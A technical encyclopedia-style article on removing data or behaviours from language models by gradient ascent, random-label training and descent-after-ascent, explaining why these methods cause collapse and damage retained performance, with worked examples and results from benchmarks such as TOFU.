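# Gradient ascent, random-label training and descent-after-ascent: removing behaviours from language models, and what it costs in general capability

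## What are gradient ascent, random-label training and descent-after-ascent?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified data, knowledge or behaviour, without training it again from scratch. Interest in it grew with large language models (LLMs), because they learn from huge collections of text and memorise some of it. In 2021, for example, the chatbot Iruda drew a lawsuit under privacy law after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*). Copyrighted books and instructions for making weapons raise similar problems. Deleting the offending text and training the model again would fix this, but retraining an LLM for every request costs far too much.

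Gradient ascent, random-label training and descent-after-ascent are among the simplest substitutes. All three are forms of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small data set. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Random-label training trains it on random continuations in place of the real ones. Descent-after-ascent starts with gradient ascent and then switches to ordinary training on text the model should still predict well.

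### Loss, gradient steps and the two data sets

An LLM handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training scores these predictions with the next-token loss. For a text $x$ and a model with weights $\theta$,

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

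where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

The gradient $g$ of the loss measures how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary training, or gradient descent, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times.

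Unlearning divides the data into a forget set $F$, which holds the examples whose influence, content or behaviour should be removed, and a retain set $R$, which holds examples on which the model should perform as before. $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the losses summed over each set, and $g_F$ and $g_R$ are their gradients.

The usual standard of success is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, still call it the gold standard. Retraining a large model is too expensive, so Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, estimated how the reference would perform by testing the original model on new text of the same kind as the forget set. This assumes that a model which never saw a given book would predict it about as well as any other unfamiliar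 book. When they set out to remove 100 books, the original model had a perplexity of 7.62 on those books (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token) and 10.11 on the new text, which became the target. Reaching that target means raising the loss per token by only about 0.28, so a method can easily overshoot it.

### One formula for the update rules

Yao and colleagues derive most of these methods from a single expression:

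$$J(\theta) = \sum_{w \in F}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q_t} \log p_\theta(q \mid w_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_{z \in R}\sum_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}).$$

This is a log-likelihood, the negative of a loss, so training increases it. The second term is ordinary training on retained text, usually a small sample of it. The first term covers the forget set, and its effect depends on $Q_t$, the distribution that supplies the "correct" token $q$ at position $t$. If $Q_t$ always returns the true token $w_t$, the first term is ordinary training too.

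Gradient ascent keeps the true token, drops the second term and multiplies the gradient by −1, so the weights move in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set.

Random-label training also drops the second term, but it keeps the sign and makes $Q_t$ uniform, so that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to be the answer. (The word "label" comes from image classification, where it means the correct category. In a language model it means the next token.) Write $g_U$ for the gradient of the loss on these random answers. This loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that minimum is about 10.8 per token. Gradient ascent has no such minimum to reach, which matters for collapse. Yao and colleagues also tried a variant in which $Q_t$ always returns the most probable wrong token.

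Reversing the first term while keeping the second gives a combined method, joint ascent-descent. Descent-after-ascent uses the same two ingredients one after the other.

| Method | Forget-set term | Retain-set term | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | True tokens, sign reversed | None | $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta g_F$ |
| Random-label training | Random tokens | None | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g_U$ |
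| Joint ascent-descent | True tokens, sign reversed | Ordinary training, in the same run | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta (g_R - \rho g_F)$ |
| Descent-after-ascent | True tokens, sign reversed, first phase only | Ordinary training, second phase only | $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_1 g_F$, then $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_2 g_R$ |

Zhao and colleagues write the joint objective as minimising the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss, where $\rho$ sets the weight on the forget loss. They note that this reduces to retraining only at $\rho = 0$. With any positive $\rho$, even perfect optimisation would produce a somewhat different model from the retrained reference.

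### Why ascent might undo training

Gradient ascent is appealing because it looks like training run backwards. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the intuition behind much of this work as ascent approximately "reverting" gradient descent. Yao and colleagues compare the model with one retrained without the forget set. The original model has seen that set, so its loss there is lower than the retrained model's would be, and raising the loss should close the gap.

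At an exact minimum of the loss on all the data, the total gradient is zero, so the forget-set gradient is the negative of the retain-set gradient, $g_F = -g_R$. A first step of ascent on the forget set is therefore the same as a first step of descent on the retain set, which supports using ascent to unlearn. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, use the same identity to compute an unlearning update without the retained data.

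The equivalence holds only at a minimum, though, and LLM training generally stops before reaching one. It also holds for only one step, because both gradients change as soon as the weights move. Ascent doesn't retrace the original path either. Each training step started from different weights, and the forget examples were scattered among the rest of the data, whereas ascent starts from the final weights and uses only the forget examples. The update rule also has no condition for stopping when the loss reaches the reference level. In practice, researchers usually run ascent for only a few passes over the data, as Yao and colleagues report.

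### Similar names for different procedures

Joint ascent-descent and descent-after-ascent are easy to confuse, partly because papers use different names for the joint method. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls it "gradient difference" and draws one random retain example for every forget example. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 18 methods on image classifiers, calls ascent with an added retain step "negative gradient plus". *UNO* (2025) uses "ascent-descent" for a version that alternates single ascent and descent steps. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) puts the joint objective under the heading "Gradient Ascent Based Unlearning", although the objective includes a retain term.

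*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses the name "ascent on the forget set" for a form of descent-after-ascent. The method runs two passes of ascent, then trains normally on the retain set for the rest of the run. The runs lasted 50 passes in total on an image classifier and 8 on a small network that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. The paper's "interleaved descent-ascent" is a hybrid that adds an ascent term to the retain training at regular intervals for the first several passes, then finishes with retain training alone.

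The order matters because in the joint method, the retain gradient counteracts the damage from ascent at every step. In the two-phase sequence, ascent runs unopposed, and the second phase has to repair the resulting model. Nothing keeps the forget loss high during that repair, so some of the unwanted material could come back. The LLM experiments of Maini and colleagues and Yao and colleagues use the joint method, so there is much less evidence for the two-phase sequence. Both groups also test a variant that replaces ordinary retain training with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's predictions on retained text have drifted from the original model's.

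### Three goals, three ways to judge success

People apply these methods to three different problems, and a good result on one can be a failure on another.

The narrowest goal is to delete the influence of particular examples, as when someone asks a company to remove their records. The right comparison here is with a model retrained without those examples, which often performs fairly well on them anyway. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained image classifiers without 100 images of one class, the new models misclassified only 15.3% of those images in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, because they had learned the class from its other images. An unlearned model that got all 100 wrong would be less like the retrained one, and its unusual errors could reveal which images someone wanted forgotten. Jang and colleagues apply a similar logic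 to text, counting a passage as forgotten once the model reproduces it less readily than it does the average passage it never saw.

Removing useful knowledge of a subject, such as how to grow dangerous pathogens, requires a different test. A model retrained without a given set of papers is a poor standard, because it may pick up the same facts from textbooks and news articles that stayed in the training data. The test is whether the unlearned model can still answer questions on the subject, including reworded ones, and near-random answers count as success.

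The third goal is to stop a behaviour, such as insulting users. Maini and colleagues call this "behavior level" unlearning and leave it out of their benchmark because they consider it part of aligning models with human values. There is no natural retrained model to compare against, since the behaviour may not trace back to any identifiable set of documents. Success is instead judged by how often the behaviour still appears on new prompts. The forget set is only a sample of the behaviour, so the training fails unless its effect spreads well beyond that set, whereas any effect on similar text outside the forget set counts as damage when the aim is to delete particular records.

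### From image classifiers to language models

The methods started out as simple baselines for new techniques to beat. Golatkar and colleagues included "negative gradient" and "random labels" in their 2019 experiments on image classifiers. Their random-label version trained on all the data and scrambled only the labels of the forget set, so it also trained on the retained data, unlike the later version for LLMs. Success depended heavily on what the forget set contained. When the task was to forget a whole class of CIFAR-10, negative gradient reached 100% error on that class, as the retrained model did, and random labels reached 88%. When the task was to forget 100 images from a class, both methods left the error on those images at zero, compared with 19.3% for retraining.

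Jang and colleagues brought gradient ascent to language models in 2022. Earlier work had mostly tried to make a classifier forget one of perhaps ten categories, whereas a passage of text is a long sequence of tokens, each chosen from about 50,000. Their method negated the training objective on the passages to be forgotten, each 200 tokens long. They tested it on GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters (weights), and the larger models lost little or no general ability. Forgetting many passages at once did cause substantial damage, which they reduced by working through the passages in smaller groups.

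That result suggested that ascent took little compute and was fairly safe, but the forget sets were small. Yao and colleagues note that studies before theirs had removed at most 128 samples. They used forget sets of up to thousands of 4,096-token chunks from the original training data of a six-billion-parameter model, and adapted random-label training to LLMs in the same study. The two methods have since become standard enough that *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) treats them as separate families of LLM unlearning. Plain ascent has lost favour as a baseline, at least for images, where Cadet and colleagues found that it consistently performed poorly and recommended the version with a retain step instead. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless describe gradient-based unlearning, the wider group that grew out of ascent, as the dominant practical alternative to retraining in 2026.

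### The tests

Four tests come up repeatedly in this literature. Two of them measure forgetting and two measure general capability.

**TOFU**, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, uses 20 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote about each of 200 invented authors. A model is fine-tuned on all the pairs, and the method being tested must then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the invented authors appear nowhere else, a model fine-tuned only on the others is an exact reference for successful forgetting. Questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts measure how much other knowledge the method damages.

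Cadet and colleagues describe the **Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP)** as a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A successful method lowers a model's score on these questions but leaves it able to answer harmless ones correctly.

**MMLU** (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Random guessing scores 25%, so a model that falls to about that level has lost the abilities the test measures.

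**HumanEval** is a set of 164 short Python programming problems, scored by running the model's code to see whether it works. Each problem is worth about 0.6 percentage points, so small changes in the score mean little.

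## Why does gradient ascent make a language model collapse?

Collapse is a sudden loss of nearly all useful output, often ending in one repeated token. Gradient ascent tends to cause it because the update gets stronger as the unwanted text becomes less likely, and because the loss has no maximum. Training therefore continues at full strength after the model has stopped producing the text. Ascent also shifts most of the probability it takes from the unwanted tokens to tokens the model already favoured.

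### The update at one token position

At each position, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Let $y$ be the target, meaning the true next token in the forget set. Its loss is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y).$$

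Gradient ascent adds $\eta$ times these derivatives to the logits. The target's logit falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and every other logit rises by $\eta p_k$. (In practice the update changes the model's weights, which then change the logits, so this describes the direction of the push at one position and not the exact result.)

The factor $1-p_y$ causes most of the trouble. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.999, one step lowers its logit by only $0.001\eta$. At a probability of 0.5 the drop is $0.5\eta$, and at 0.01 it is $0.99\eta$. Ascent therefore has little effect on a token that the model has memorised with near certainty, and the most effect on tokens that already have a low probability. Unlearning needs roughly the reverse. The same factor can make the damage look sudden, because the loss rises slowly at first and then faster.

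Ordinary training uses the same derivatives with the sign flipped, so the target's logit rises by $\eta(1-p_y)$. As training succeeds, $p_y$ approaches 1 and this increase shrinks toward zero. The loss also can't go below zero. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this lower bound, along with some smoothness assumptions, to prove in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* that descent converges without collapse.

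Under ascent, the loss has no matching upper limit. It is 13.8 at a probability of one in a million and 230 at $10^{-100}$, and it keeps rising as the probability falls. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that the objective therefore has no stationary point, which is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero and training can settle.

Huang and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, to isolate the effect of the gradient's sign. They trained normally on the retain set and added either ascent or descent on the forget set, with the same range of weights on the forget term. At every weight they tried, ascent reduced performance on real-world questions more than descent did and moved the model further from the original.

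In a real network, something eventually limits the loss, even if it is only the largest number the computer can store. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a bounded replacement for ascent, assumes that logits stay bounded in practice because of finite-precision arithmetic and layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal activations. This assumption is reasonable for a short, well-behaved run but less safe for ascent, because layer normalisation doesn't stop the output weights from growing. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) analyses ascent on a multilayer perceptron, the type of network used in an LLM's feedforward layers. It proves that the logits become large as the loss approaches its maximum and that weights and gradients can grow without bound. Growth in one layer can speed up growth in another, because each layer's gradient contains the weights of the layers above it as factors.

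A limit set by the hardware is far too high to protect the model. *BLADE* caps the forget loss at $\tau \log V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ is a constant that the user chooses. At $\tau = 1$, the cap equals the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. Without such a cap, gradient ascent can push the loss well past this level, because the model can give the target token a probability far below $1/V$.

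### Where the probability goes

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The first is the target and $\eta = 1$. One step of ascent changes the logits by −0.40, +0.30, +0.08 and +0.02. Softmax multiplies each old probability by $e$ raised to its logit change, which gives 0.402, 0.405, 0.087 and 0.020, and then divides by their sum, 0.914. The table shows the result of this step and four more.

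| Steps | Target | Runner-up | Third token | Fourth token | Loss on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.646 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.838 | 0.073 | 0.015 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.940 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.979 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 6.13 |

In the first step, the target token's probability falls by 0.160 and the runner-up's rises by 0.143. The runner-up therefore receives 89% of the probability the target lost, although it started with only 75% of the probability outside the target. A likely token gains more probability because its logit rises by more and because softmax applies that rise to a larger starting probability.

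After that single step the target is no longer the most likely token, so for many purposes the model has already "forgotten" it. But ascent continues, and by the fifth step the runner-up has almost all the probability. The third and fourth tokens have lost most of theirs, although the training didn't target them.

Training a model to make one answer less likely also lowers the probability of most other answers, and the lost probability moves to whichever answer was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They used it to explain why even preferred answers become less likely when direct preference optimization (DPO) runs for too long. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and lowers the probability of the rejected ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) traces the effect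 to improperly applied gradient ascent.

The squeeze is worse when the target is already unlikely. If the target is the 0.02 token from the same four probabilities, one step lowers it to 0.005, a drop of only 0.015. The top token rises from 0.60 to 0.69, while the other two fall from 0.30 to 0.25 and from 0.08 to 0.05. Those two tokens supply more than four-fifths of the probability that moves, even though neither is the target. Any long run of ascent reaches this state, because ascent is meant to make its targets unlikely.

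### From a wrong answer to a repeated token

This explains only how a model becomes confidently wrong at one position. Such a model could still write fluent sentences with the wrong names in them. The output becomes a single repeated token only if the same token is the most likely one in many different contexts.

The output layer suggests how that could happen. In a typical LLM, the logit of token $k$ at position $t$ is the dot product $w_k \cdot h_t$, where $w_k$ is a weight vector belonging to the token and $h_t$ is the hidden state, the vector that the rest of the network computes for that position. One step of ascent on the forget set changes the token's weight vector by

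$$\Delta w_k = \eta \sum_t \left(p_{k,t} - \mathbf{1}[y_t = k]\right) h_t,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_t = k]$ equals 1 if $k$ is the true token at position $t$ and 0 otherwise. A word that occurs often in the forget set gets many downward pushes. A token that never occurs there gets only upward ones. If the hidden states at different positions point in broadly similar directions, that token's logit rises at all of them, including positions in unrelated text. Its higher probability then earns it a bigger rise at the next step. Once it starts to win, each copy the model generates also becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

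This is an inference from the update rule, and it leaves out changes in the deeper layers. Repetition isn't unique to ascent, since Ren and Sutherland also discuss it as a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. But the inference agrees with Huang and colleagues' definition, which says a model has collapsed if it assigns the same token a probability close to 1 in almost every context.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods and found behaviour of this kind in the ascent-based group, which includes plain ascent and NPO (a form of ascent that weakens as training proceeds). Models trained with these methods tended to produce abnormal repeated tokens. Some also chose "I don't know" very often when the researchers added it as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subject. The rate dropped towards chance when the options were shuffled,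 which shows that the models had been picking a position on the list regardless of its content, rather than admitting ignorance.

### How fast the model diverges

*Negative Preference Optimization* proves how quickly ascent moves away from the starting model in a simple case. The model is a logistic classifier with two classes, which gives class 1 the probability $\text{sigmoid}(x \cdot \theta)$ for an input $x$. There are $n$ forget examples in $d$ dimensions, and the theorem needs four assumptions:

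- There are no more forget examples than dimensions ($n \le d$), and the examples are linearly independent.
- The starting weights have bounded length.
- The length of each input lies between two fixed positive limits.
- The inputs are nearly orthogonal, so that the dot product of any two is at most $C_0/n$ in size for some constant $C_0$.

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the forget examples. Then after $t$ steps of ascent with learning rate $\eta$,

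$$C_1 \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \lVert X(\theta_t - \theta_0)\rVert \;\le\; C_2 \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The middle quantity measures how far the logits on the forget examples have moved in total. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the limits in the assumptions but not on $t$, so the movement is proportional to the number of steps.

The proof follows the single-token argument closely. Each step pushes an example's logit away from its true label by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that label. As ascent proceeds, $p$ falls and $1-p$ rises, so the push never drops below its starting size and never exceeds a fixed maximum. Near-orthogonality ensures that the pushes from all the other examples can cancel at most half of an example's own. Every step therefore moves every logit by an amount between two fixed positive limits, and adding up $t$ such steps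 gives a straight line. The four-token table shows the same pattern: the loss rises by 0.31 in the first step and 1.89 in the fifth, and the increase settles towards 2 per step. A loss that grows linearly means a probability that shrinks exponentially. (NPO, in the same setting, diverges only logarithmically.)

An LLM doesn't satisfy most of these assumptions. It chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, its internal features change during training, and passages of text have too much in common to be nearly orthogonal. The theorem therefore can't predict the step at which a given LLM will fail. But it does show that the divergence doesn't depend on anything specific to deep networks, since it also occurs in one of the simplest classifiers.

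A small experiment in the same paper shows that gradient ascent can come close to the unlearning target and then move away from it. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples drawn from two artificial distributions, then compared its predictions with those of a retrained reference. On the forget set, the KL divergence between the two started at 1.70. Ascent brought it below 0.005 within 1,200 steps, so the predictions on that set nearly matched the reference. But the run continued to 2,000 steps, and the model's predictions on the retain set drifted steadily away from the reference.

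### The collapse on TOFU

The same researchers ran ascent on a Llama-2-7B-chat model trained on TOFU. For the 5% task, which covers 10 authors, they made ten passes over the 200 question-and-answer pairs in batches of 32, or about 60 steps, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They averaged the results over five runs.

TOFU has two main scores. Model utility combines three measures, each taken on retained authors, real authors and world facts: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference on the forget set. It is the p-value of a statistical test on the two models' relative probabilities for wrong and right answers, so a value above 0.05 means the test found no statistically significant difference between the models.

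Utility fell from around 0.6 to zero during the run. Forget quality rose briefly, peaked below 0.05 and then dropped by many orders of magnitude. Over the same period, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on questions about world facts, climbed quickly. The output turned into gibberish.

A utility of zero doesn't prove that the model had lost every ability, because utility is a harmonic mean of nine measurements and goes to zero if any one of them does. But the sample answers leave little doubt that the damage was severe. When asked who was the first president of the United States, the model trained with plain ascent produced "narr narr narr" and continued like that. It gave the same output to questions about a retained author and a forgotten author.

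Past the peak, further ascent lowered forget quality as well as general ability, so it was not trading one for the other. A model that never saw the 10 authors would still answer questions about them in fluent English, with invented details, whereas a model that can only write "narr" cannot.

Forgetting fewer authors didn't avoid the problem. In the 1% task, which covers two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth of 12 steps and then fell sharply. In the 10% task, forget quality again never reached 0.05.

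Ascent doesn't always wreck a model on TOFU. Huang and colleagues report that plain ascent on a Llama-2 model of the same size left utility almost unchanged, at 0.633 compared with 0.635 before unlearning. Overlap with the true answers fell from 0.99 to 0.49 on the forget set, not far from the retrained model's 0.41, and from 0.98 to 0.90 on the retain set. So a gentle enough run can keep the model intact and stop it reciting most of the forget-set answers, but forget quality in this run was only 0.014, below the 0.05 threshold.

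### Breakdown within tens of steps

Yin and colleagues (2026) observed a faster failure when they ran plain ascent on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in the 10% task, using one example per step and a constant learning rate. Within about ten steps, the loss on the retain set had reached the hundreds. Uniform guessing over this model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.8 per token. If the reported figure is a per-token average, as is usual, the model had become far worse than random guessing at predicting text it was supposed to retain.

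The run started from a model that had already been trained, with a variant of NPO, to forget the same authors. That training had removed very little. The model still scored 0.89 out of a maximum of 1 on an average of four measures of how much forget-set content remained. The earlier training is therefore unlikely to explain the breakdown.

At the checkpoint the researchers evaluated, utility was 0.000 and the answers to forget-set questions had no overlap with the true ones. The researchers also measured the log-probability of the right token minus that of its strongest rival, at the position in each answer where the model was least certain. In the retrained reference, this gap averaged −4.0, which makes the rival about 55 times as likely as the right token. After ascent it averaged about −75, a ratio of more than $10^{32}$. This is far more suppression than any sensible definition of forgetting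 requires, and it is what one would expect from an update that doesn't weaken as the right token becomes less likely. These final figures come from a single starting model, so the exact numbers may differ for others.

Yin and colleagues left plain ascent out of their main comparison of 14 methods because it doesn't converge. They did include joint ascent-descent, which adds a retain term to oppose the ascent. Models with one and three billion parameters kept a good part of their utility under this method, but the model with eight billion had a utility of 0.001. A retain term can hold ascent back only if it is strong enough to balance the ascent term, which doesn't weaken by itself.

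The TOFU samples in *Negative Preference Optimization* show partial protection of this kind. With a retain term, the model correctly answered a question about a retained author. It also named George Washington as the first president, but then produced "narrative narrator narrative". On questions about forgotten authors, it still repeated "narr".

### Why shorter and slower runs only delay collapse

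The risk of collapse is the main reason for keeping ascent to a few passes. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that ascent often works on small forget sets but that a long run can make the model practically unusable.

A lower learning rate helps in much the same way as a shorter run. In the divergence theorem, the distance travelled depends on $\eta t$, the learning rate times the number of steps, so halving the rate only doubles the number of steps the model takes to reach the same point. In the artificial classification task, the researchers gave ascent a learning rate of 0.0005, a tenth of the rate they used for NPO, to keep it stable for 2,000 steps. The model's predictions on the retain set still diverged.

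Many training runs, including those on TOFU, also reduce the learning rate steadily to zero. This stops ascent, but at a point the schedule sets in advance, whatever state the model is in by then. Multiplying the ascent loss by a small constant does even less when there is no other loss, because the standard optimiser, AdamW, rescales its steps to compensate for the overall size of the gradient. The model therefore moves about as far as before.

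Early stopping means checking the model during the run and keeping a version from before the collapse. It can work, but it depends on knowing when to stop, and *Negative Preference Optimization* reports that the right moment varied greatly between cases, with no clear pattern. That moment can also pass quickly. In the 5% task, the researchers evaluated the model once per pass, or about every six steps. A failure as fast as the one Yin and colleagues recorded could begin and mostly finish between two such checks.

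One possible rule is to stop when the forget loss reaches the level expected of a retrained model, such as the rise of 0.28 per token that Yao and colleagues were aiming for. The first step in the four-token example already overshoots this, with a rise of 0.31, though a step that large would be unusual in practice. A more serious problem is that an average can hide uneven changes. A mean rise of 0.28 could come from every token rising by 0.28, or from one token in ten rising by 2.8 while the rest stay the same. Ascent tends to produce the uneven outcome because it has the largest effect on tokens that are already unlikely and almost none on the best-memorised ones.

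The forget loss also doesn't measure damage to the rest of the model. Two runs can reach the same forget loss with very different amounts of damage elsewhere, depending in part on how much the forget and retain data have in common. A workable stopping rule would therefore have to track the model's performance on other text as well. The person running the ascent has to choose that text and decide how much damage is acceptable, since the ascent update determines neither.

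## Why does raising the loss on some data damage performance on other data?

A model uses the same weights for all its predictions, so an update that worsens its predictions on some data usually changes its predictions on other data too. Gradient ascent can therefore damage performance on text outside the forget set long before the model collapses. The amount of damage depends on how heavily the model relies on the same weights for both kinds of text.

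### The effect of one step

One step of gradient ascent moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_F$. If the step is small, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$L_R(\theta + \eta g_F) - L_R(\theta) \approx \eta \langle g_F, g_R \rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle g_F, g_R \rangle$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, it is positive and ascent raises both losses. The retain loss barely changes if the gradients are perpendicular, and falls if they oppose each other.

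By the same approximation, the forget loss rises by $\eta \lVert g_F \rVert^2$. Dividing the change in retain loss by this amount gives the damage per unit of forgetting, $\langle g_F, g_R \rangle / \lVert g_F \rVert^2$, and the learning rate cancels out. If this ratio stays at 0.25, raising the forget loss by 0.4 raises the retain loss by about 0.1, whether ascent takes one step or ten smaller ones. A lower learning rate therefore slows the damage and the forgetting equally. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) similarly finds that the inner product determines the minimum drop in retain performance for a given amount of forgetting. Some methods avoid the first-order damage by keeping their updates perpendicular to the retain gradient, as *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) proposes.

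In a linear model, the overlap between gradients comes from shared features. If the model predicts $x \cdot \theta$ and its loss is half the squared error, the gradient for one example is its error $e$ times its features $x$. For a forgotten example $x_f$ and a retained example $x_q$, the inner product of the gradients is $e_f e_q \langle x_f, x_q \rangle$. If the examples have no features in common, this product is zero and a gradient step on one doesn't affect the other. Each feature they share adds a term to the product and so contributes to the effect.

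Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove a version of this for many steps. They delete one example from a linear regression by gradient ascent and compare the result with retraining. Apart from a term that shrinks as the data set grows, the expected extra squared error on a retained example is proportional to $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2$, so doubling the overlap quadruples the extra error. They find a similar pattern in a network that classifies handwritten digits. After ascent on all the 9s, the network lost the most accuracy, relative to retraining, on the digits whose internal representations were closest to those of a 9.

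At an exact minimum of the training loss, $g_F = -g_R$, so the inner product in the first-order formula is negative and the first step of ascent should lower the retain loss. A penalty on large weights can instead leave both gradients pointing the same way even at the end of training, in which case the first step raises the retain loss. Even when the identity holds, it covers only the total loss on the retained training data, so individual examples and new text can still get worse. Later steps add a further increase in the retain loss that depends on its curvature and grows with the square of the forget gradient, which tends to get larger as ascent proceeds.

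### The right score on a random forget set

The overlap formula gives the damage from a step, but it doesn't give the forget loss to aim for. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, begin with forget sets chosen at random from the training data, where the target is easy to work out. A retrained reference has never seen these examples, so for that model they are no different from test data. It should score about equally well on both:

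$$P\left(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_F| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the reference's accuracy and $|F|$ is the number of forget examples. For 500 examples, the chance of a gap of at least 10 percentage points is below 0.0001. For 10 examples, the bound is greater than 1, so it gives no information.

Suppose an image classifier gets 100% of its training images right and 93% of new ones. After unlearning, it should get about 93% of the forget set right. Ascent can usefully lower accuracy on the forget set by seven points, but any further drop makes the model less like one trained without that set.

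A run that stopped at 93% would satisfy the bound, so the bound doesn't prove that ascent must fail. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also claim that degrading performance on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance, but this doesn't follow from the bound alone. A model could learn to get the forget examples wrong and still do well on new ones, although it would not resemble the retrained reference.

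### When doing nothing is better

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues then solve a small case exactly. They use logistic regression, a two-class model, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights and an exponential loss, which makes the equations easier to solve. Joint ascent-descent minimises the average loss on the retain set minus the average loss on the forget set, plus the penalty.

Consider a single feature that always points to the correct class, with a value of 1 when it is present, and assume that examples with this feature share no others with the rest of the data. Let $|R_j|$ and $|F_j|$ be the numbers of retained and forgotten examples that have it, and let $|D| = |R| + |F|$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w = c\,e^{-w}$ for the feature's weight $w$. The solution is $w = W(c)$, where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(c)e^{W(c)} = c$. The three training procedures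 differ only in $c$:

$$c_{\text{original}} = \frac{|R_j| + |F_j|}{\lambda |D|}, \qquad c_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{|R_j|}{\lambda |R|}, \qquad c_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{|R_j|}{|R|} - \frac{|F_j|}{|F|}\right).$$

Take 1,000 retained examples, 600 of them with the feature, and 200 forget examples, 60 of them with the feature. Set $\lambda = 1$.

| Model | $c$ | Weight | Distance from retrained weight |
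|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 660/1,200 = 0.55 | 0.377 | 0.024 |
| Retrained | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 0.402 | 0 |
| Joint ascent-descent | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.237 | 0.165 |

Joint ascent-descent moves the weight in the wrong direction, leaving it almost seven times as far from the retrained weight as it was in the original model. The feature appears in 30% of the forget examples and 60% of the retained ones, so deleting the forget set makes the feature more common and retraining raises its weight. Ascent instead lowers the weight, because doing so increases the loss on the 60 forget examples that have the feature. Stopping early doesn't help, since even the first step moves away from the retrained weight.

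The outcome depends on the make-up of the forget set. With these totals, the joint method moves the weight the wrong way if between 18 and 119 of the 200 forget examples have the feature. At 120, the forget set has the same 60% share as the retain set, which is what random selection would produce on average. Retraining without the forget set then leaves the weight unchanged at 0.402. But in the joint method the two loss terms cancel exactly, and the remaining penalty pulls the weight to zero, so the model loses a useful feature.

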